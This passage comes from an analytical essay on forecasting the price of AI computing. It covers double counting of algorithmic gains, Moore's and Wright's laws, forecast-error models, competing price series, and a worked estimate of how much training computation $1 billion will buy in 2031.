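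The hardware share also depends on the workload. Rated speed per dollar understates the hardware gain on long agent sessions. If that gain were 2-fold a year, the hardware share would be 27%. H100 rents rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, so hardware raised costs for customers who rented them in that period.

### How forecasts count software twice

Hernandez and Brown combined hardware and software by multiplying the growth in training operations by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. The largest AI training runs used 300,000 times as many operations in 2018 as in 2012, and algorithms had become about 25 times as efficient, so their "effective compute" had grown about 7.5 million-fold. This doesn't count any gain twice, because the first number counts operations and the second measures how much each operation achieves.

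Multiplying a price trend by a software trend counts software gains twice if the price trend already includes better algorithms. For example, a forecaster estimating how many answers of a fixed quality a constant budget will buy might assume that software improves threefold a year. If the price trend already includes that gain, applying it again overstates the annual growth factor threefold.

| Method | Price term | Software term | Growth per year | Growth in three years |
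|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price, then software | 1.49 | 3 | 4.5-fold | 89-fold |
| Fixed-performance price alone | 13 | None | 13-fold | 2,197-fold |
| Fixed-performance price, then software | 13 | 3 | 39-fold | about 59,000-fold |

The last row counts software twice, so after three years it overstates the second row's result by a factor of 27. The first two rows avoid this error but still differ 25-fold, because the threefold rate leaves out much of what makes fixed-performance prices fall.

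The 13-fold rate doesn't belong in a forecast like Cotra's, even one without a separate software term, because the rate measures how quickly existing capabilities get cheaper to use. Her forecast is about training a model more capable than any before it.

Partial double counting is harder to spot. Measured chip performance includes improvements in the software that runs on the chip, and those improvements alone raised some training speeds on Nvidia's chips by up to 85%. A software gain calculated from prices includes the same kind of improvement, so multiplying it by the gain in measured chip performance counts that improvement twice. Hernandez and Brown's estimate is safer to combine with measured chip performance because it counts operations, and that count doesn't change when a chip performs them faster.

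## Turning past trends into forecasts

A forecast needs a rate of decline and some idea of how wrong that rate could be. Published rates for AI computing range from 7% to more than 90% a year, and most are based on two or three years of data. Researchers have tested how well such rates predict later prices, but mostly for products with much longer records, such as chemicals, solar panels and transistors.

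### Moore's law and Wright's law

The simplest method assumes that a cost will keep falling at its past rate. It gets its name from Intel's Gordon Moore, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any exponential fall in cost:

cost in year t = cost in year 0 × e^(−μt)

Here μ is the log rate of decline.

The other standard method depends on how much of the product the industry has made. Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of airplane manufacturing, holds that the cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles:

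cost = A × (cumulative production)^(−w)

A is a constant, and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

If cumulative production grows at a steady log rate g, then μ = w × g and the two laws give the same forecast. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5-fold a year, a log rate of 0.92. The price per unit of rated performance has been falling at a log rate of 0.40. Dividing 0.40 by 0.92 gives a w of about 0.44, so each doubling of cumulative production would lower the price by 26%.

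The laws give different forecasts when production changes pace. If growth in chip sales slowed to 1.5-fold a year, prices under Wright's law would fall 16% a year instead of 33%, or 2.4-fold over five years instead of 7.3-fold. Wright's law is therefore better for forecasting how a collapse in AI investment would affect prices, provided that production is what makes chips cheaper.

It isn't certain that growing production causes costs to fall. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, point out that falling costs can also increase production, because cheaper products sell more. They also cite studies of technologies that improved quickly although production had hardly grown. The short record for AI chips doesn't fit Wright's law well either. Sales of computing power grew about sixfold a year in 2023, yet performance per dollar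 barely rose until mid-2024. Sales growth then slowed to 2.5-fold a year, and performance per dollar started doubling every year. But Wright's law is about costs, and Nvidia's prices during the 2023 shortage were probably a poor guide to its costs.

### How well the two laws forecast

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, mainly chemicals, energy sources and computer hardware. The data for each technology covered 10 to 39 years of annual production and inflation-adjusted costs. The paper tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each one to the data up to a past year and checking its forecasts against what happened later, and repeated this for many starting years.

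| Formula | What the cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, one year behind | Last year's cumulative production | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Almost as good, slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse over short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worse over long horizons |
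| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well, forecast badly |

Nordhaus's formula performed so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. It has two explanatory variables that move together, which gave it enough freedom to fit noise in the data.

The forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so what the series measures matters far more than which formula extends it.

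Moore's and Wright's laws were almost equally accurate because production of almost every technology grew roughly exponentially. Lafond and colleagues worked out the forecast errors to expect from Wright's law and tested them on 51 products. Wright's law has an advantage over Moore's only if past production grew unevenly, because steady growth doesn't show how costs respond when growth changes. In their data, production growth was mostly smooth.

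Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, concentrated on Moore's law and on the size of its errors. They treated the cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year − μ + random shock

Shocks add up in this model, so a shock in one year shifts every later cost. Farmer and Lafond therefore started each forecast at the latest price. Nagy and colleagues had fitted a line through the whole record. The latest price often didn't fall on that line, so their forecasts could be well off even in the first year.

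Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They estimated each rate of change from only five yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The forecast errors grew with the horizon almost exactly as their model predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. A shock in one year tends to continue into the next, and once the model allowed for that, its predicted errors matched the actual ones.

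One set of trend forecasts had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, actual progress was a little slower than predicted. In a 2021 test on six energy technologies, every method predicted slower cost falls than actually happened, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). These results give no good reason to adjust a trend forecast up or down by default.

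The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond left out include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They chose which technologies to keep by looking at each one's full record, which a forecaster with a new series can't do. Their error estimates are therefore probably a little too low for AI.

### Why a short record makes a poor five-year forecast

For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the random walk gives:

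expected squared error (in logs) = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The τ inside the brackets comes from the shocks between now and the target year, which cannot be predicted however much data there is. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated rate. That error repeats in every year of the forecast, so this term grows with the square of the horizon. More data reduces it by making the estimated rate more accurate.

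For five years ahead, the term in brackets is 13.3 with three years of data and 5.4 with sixty. Turning these into ranges for AI chips requires a value of K, which has to come from other technologies because three changes are too few to estimate it. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also tend to have bigger shocks, with K roughly equal to 0.02 + 0.76 × the log rate. Transistor costs fell at a log rate of 0.50 a year with shocks of 0.24, and memory chip costs at 0.45 with shocks of 0.38. AI chips, at 0.40, would have a K of about 0.32.

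| Yearly changes in the record | τ + τ²/m for five years | Typical error | Range around a 7.3-fold fall (two-in-three chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 3.3-fold | 2.2-fold to 24-fold |
| 15 | 6.7 | 2.3-fold | 3.2-fold to 17-fold |
| 60 | 5.4 | 2.1-fold | 3.5-fold to 16-fold |

Allowing for shocks that persist would widen every range.

Estimating K from the same short record multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by a further (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3), where m is the number of changes in the record. With three changes, the divisor is zero and the expected squared error is infinite.

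Quarterly data don't solve the problem of a short record, because in the random walk the best estimate of the rate uses only the first and last prices. The points in between only help to estimate K. Epoch AI's series of chip purchases has 12 quarterly points but covers less than three years. Its published interval of 36% to 66% a year gives a 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold gain over five years. This range is much narrower than the one in the first row of the table because it leaves out future shocks.

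Sixty years of data help only if the rate has stayed the same. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors shrank as the record grew to 16 years, the longest they could test on enough technologies. In Nordhaus's history of computing, however, the log rate ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 across postwar decades. The table suggests 15 years of data from one kind of product as a compromise, since that is enough to remove most of the avoidable error.

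### Five series over five years

The choice of series can matter more than all of this. Here are five published rates, each extended for five years:

| Series | Yearly fall in cost | Fall over five years | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, matched-model index (Zhu) | 7% | 1.4-fold | How much cheaper will the models on today's price list get while they stay on sale? |
| GPU catalogue of 2022 (Epoch AI) | 25% | 4.1-fold | How much less will a typical GPU cost per unit of rated 32-bit speed? |
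| Chip purchases, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 33% | 7.3-fold | How much less will AI companies pay per unit of rated performance (TPP)? |
| AI models, hedonic index (Zhu) | 40% | 13-fold | How much will the list price of a given capability fall across the whole market? |
| Cost of a fixed benchmark score | 92% | about 370,000-fold | How little could a customer pay for a result that AI can already produce? |

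Something that costs $1,000 today would cost about $700 in five years at the first rate and about a quarter of a cent at the last.

The two rates for AI models come from the same set of posted prices. A company that signs a contract for a particular model should plan with the 7% rate, because almost all of the remaining fall goes to customers who switch models. An economist converting total spending into real output needs the hedonic rate. That rate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from a 1.7-fold to an 86-fold fall over five years.

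The 370,000-fold figure is the least suitable for a long forecast because the decline slows over time. The cost of reaching a given score falls about 66% a quarter when models first reach it, but only about 32% a quarter two years later. If the decline slows evenly over two years and then stays at 32% a quarter, the cost falls about 37,000-fold over five years, a tenth of the figure in the table. For a score that models reached two years ago, the cost falls about 2,300-fold over the same five years.

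These falls are still very large, and nobody has five years of data on them. They also don't describe what the best AI of 2031 will cost to use.

### Did the 2022 trend hold?

The trend from the 2022 catalogue is one of the few published hardware trends that can be checked against later data. Epoch AI found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which means it grew 33% a year. Its later series of chip purchases shows growth of 49% a year.

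The 2022 trend would have predicted a 2.2-fold gain in performance per dollar from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. The actual gain was 2.5-fold, well within the two-in-three range of 1.4-fold to 3.3-fold. That range is based on 15 years of data and assumes shocks of typical size for a technology improving at that rate.

However, the two series measure performance differently. The 2022 study used FP32 speed on general-purpose cores, while the later series uses TPP, which counts tensor cores and takes the number format with the highest score. The table below shows the later series recalculated in other units, using Epoch AI's sales and price data.

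| Measure, first quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2025 | Yearly growth in performance per dollar |
|---|---|
| TPP, line fitted to all quarters | 49% |
| TPP, first quarter to last | 40% |
| TPP, with the GB300 rated at FP8 instead of FP4 | about 30% |
| TPP, main Nvidia chips only | 46% |
| FP32 on general-purpose cores, main Nvidia chips only | about 6% |

The change from FP32 to TPP therefore accounts for more than the whole gap between 33% and 49%. In the old unit, AI companies gained almost nothing by moving to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The GB200's general-purpose cores are about a third faster than the H100's, but the chip costs over 40% more. (The 6% assumes that the GB300's general-purpose cores are as fast as the GB200's.)

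The 2022 sample was full of gaming cards, whose prices rose slowly, while the later series covers expensive AI chips. The trend held up partly by luck, because the effects of the new unit and the new set of chips roughly cancelled out.

The third row is the most useful for forecasting because it excludes the jump in the GB300's rating that comes only from FP4. This lowers yearly growth by about 10 percentage points, bringing it close to the 2022 trend.

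### Hardware prices in AI forecasts

In her 2020 report, Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and stop falling once a dollar bought 10²⁴ operations. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent relatively little time on this part of the forecast.

Her 2025 figure was about right. In October 2025, an H100 rented on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour and running at a third of its peak speed delivered about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. After correcting for inflation since 2020, that is a little over twice what she expected, so the price of computing was roughly one halving ahead of her schedule. Rents were at a low point that month, and by March 2026 an H100 delivered 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar.

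Cotra's lower figure for hardware growth had little effect on her conclusion. Over five years, growth of 49% a year instead of her 32% multiplies the computing a budget can buy by 1.8. The gap is larger for algorithms, which she assumed improve 30% a year. The later estimate is threefold a year, which makes a difference of about 65 times over five years. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox re-ran Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model with Epoch AI's measured growth rates, and the estimated arrival of AI as capable as people moved from 2043 to 2030.

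Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for using single fixed values for the price halving time and for algorithmic progress instead of ranges that change over time. The error formula supports his criticism, because a single halving time doesn't show the typical forecast error, which is about 2-fold over five years even when the record is long.

The ceiling of 10²⁴ hardly affects forecasts for the next few decades, because at a constant halving time of 2.5 years, prices would not reach it until about 2078.

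Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* puts the limit much closer. It assumes that transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of a single silicon atom, and projects that GPUs will stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32. Its dataset covers 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, and transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all of the progress in it.

Whether chips have already reached that limit depends on which operations are counted. The GB200's general-purpose cores do about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in FP32, just below the bottom of the range. Its tensor cores do more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in TF32, which some researchers count as 32-bit arithmetic. By that count, Nvidia passed the top of the range before the plateau was due to begin. The model predicts only speed. In an online discussion of *Predicting GPU performance*, the researchers said they had wanted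 to forecast speed per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends recent trends to the end of the decade. It projects that the total computing power of installed AI chips will grow 2.3-fold a year, and that the largest training runs will grow 4- to 5-fold a year, to about 1,000 times the size of the largest runs in 2025.

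So far, growth has been at or slightly above those rates. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that new computing capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year and training computation 5-fold. But there is only a year of data since the projection, and both estimates also include earlier years.

The price of chips affects how much money the projected growth would require. Installed capacity that grows 2.3-fold a year is 64 times as large after five years. Yearly spending on chips has to rise about 9-fold over that period if performance per dollar grows 49% a year, and about 16-fold if it grows 33% a year. Investors might be able to finance the first increase but not the second.

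The projection also cannot hold indefinitely. The largest training runs use about 2.5% of installed capacity while they are running. If runs keep growing about twice as fast as capacity, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after five or six years, unless developers let it run for longer.

### Where the trend could break

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some of their 53 technologies had sudden changes in trend, but argue that these breaks weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. The forecast errors they measured include those breaks. AI chips may be harder to forecast, because one company sells most of them and several of the recent gains can happen only once.

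**Limits of shrinking.** Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* cites an estimate that chips of the current kind could still do about 200 times as many operations per joule. Approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physics requires to erase a bit, would allow about a million-fold gain.

Energy also limits how far the price can fall. Under the assumptions behind the H100's break-even rent of $1.80 an hour, electricity accounts for about 10 cents. If chips, buildings and staff were free, computing would cost about 17 times less, and a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would bring that to about 3,500 times less. Cotra's ceiling is a few million times her 2025 figure, so reaching it would require a new kind of chip or far cheaper electricity.

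At 33% to 49% growth a year, a 3,500-fold gain would take 20 to 30 years. This limit therefore doesn't affect a five-year forecast, although progress could slow well before chips reach it.

Nvidia already relies on more than shrinking transistors to make its chips faster. Its chips had grown close to the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print, so Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon into one chip. This raises the speed per chip, but the buyer pays for twice as much silicon. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 speed of each year's fastest chip grew 68.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, while its launch price grew 22.7%. Speed per dollar therefore grew only about 37% a year, so a forecaster who extends the speed trend will overestimate how fast computing gets cheaper.

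**Low-precision formats.** FP4 permanently lowers the price of suitable work, but the gain doesn't recur every year. If the workload can use FP4, a better forecast starts from the lower price and then extends the 30% growth rate that excludes the FP4 gain.

Among each year's fastest Nvidia chips, memory size and bandwidth per dollar grew less than 6% a year. Memory was already the part of the chip improving most slowly when the 2026 shortage raised its price. A part that improves slowly makes up a growing share of the total cost. For example, if a task spends half its time on arithmetic, which gets 29% cheaper each year, and half on reading memory, which gets 7% cheaper, the whole task costs 2.3 times less after five years, while the arithmetic alone costs 5.6 times less. Memory then accounts for about four-fifths of the remaining cost.

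**Seller margins.** Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much rated performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, because Google pays only the cost of having its chips made. Google has recently started selling TPUs to outside customers. If competition brought everyone's prices down to that level, buyers would get a one-time gain equal to about 2.3 years of the current trend, and a line fitted through that period would overstate the later rate. Wider margins would have the opposite effect, so prices can stay flat despite real technical progress.

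Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's AI chips can generate with a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year. Customers' token use has been growing about 10-fold a year. The report forecast that a shortage would raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller, cheaper ones. GPU rents did keep rising until at least October.

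The two growth rates aren't strictly comparable, because token counts include small models that need little computing. Epoch AI stresses that its demand estimates are very uncertain. But the comparison shows why a technology trend can be right about chips and still be wrong for several years about what customers pay.

### Choosing a series for a question

The steps below use one example: how much training computation will $1 billion buy in 2031?

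1. Decide what the money buys. A developer training a model pays for operations, so the forecast needs a series of chip prices or rents. A company budgeting for a chatbot needs the price of tokens or completed tasks.

2. Check what the rest of the forecast already includes. If it has a separate term for better algorithms, the price series must leave software out, or the forecast counts the same gain twice. This rules out the hedonic index and the cost of a fixed benchmark score.

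3. Ask whether money is the real limit. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* argues that if the big AI companies are short of time and not of money, the computing they spend on language models should grow with GPUs' peak speed and number of cores. A price series would then be the wrong tool. In the example, the budget is fixed, so price matters.

4. Match the unit to the work. If FP8 becomes the standard for training around 2028, as past adoption suggests, 4-bit speed shouldn't count. Performance per dollar at FP8 or above has grown about 30% a year since 2023.

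5. Compare the length of the record with the horizon. The 30% rate comes from less than three years of data, which is too short for a five-year forecast. The 2022 catalogue covers 15 years and gives 33%. The two nearly agree, so the longer record is the safer choice.

6. Pick a starting price that isn't distorted by a shortage. Five years is long enough for companies to add chips, so the H100's break-even rate of $1.80 an hour is a better start than the latest rent. At a third of peak speed, $1 billion buys about 6.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

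7. Calculate the forecast and its range. At 33% a year, $1 billion in today's money would buy about 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations in 2031. The two-in-three range is 1.5 × 10²⁷ to 5 × 10²⁷.

8. Test the forecast against a break. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, while buyers were waiting for Blackwell. If growth were that slow for all five years, $1 billion would buy only about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, well below the bottom of the range.
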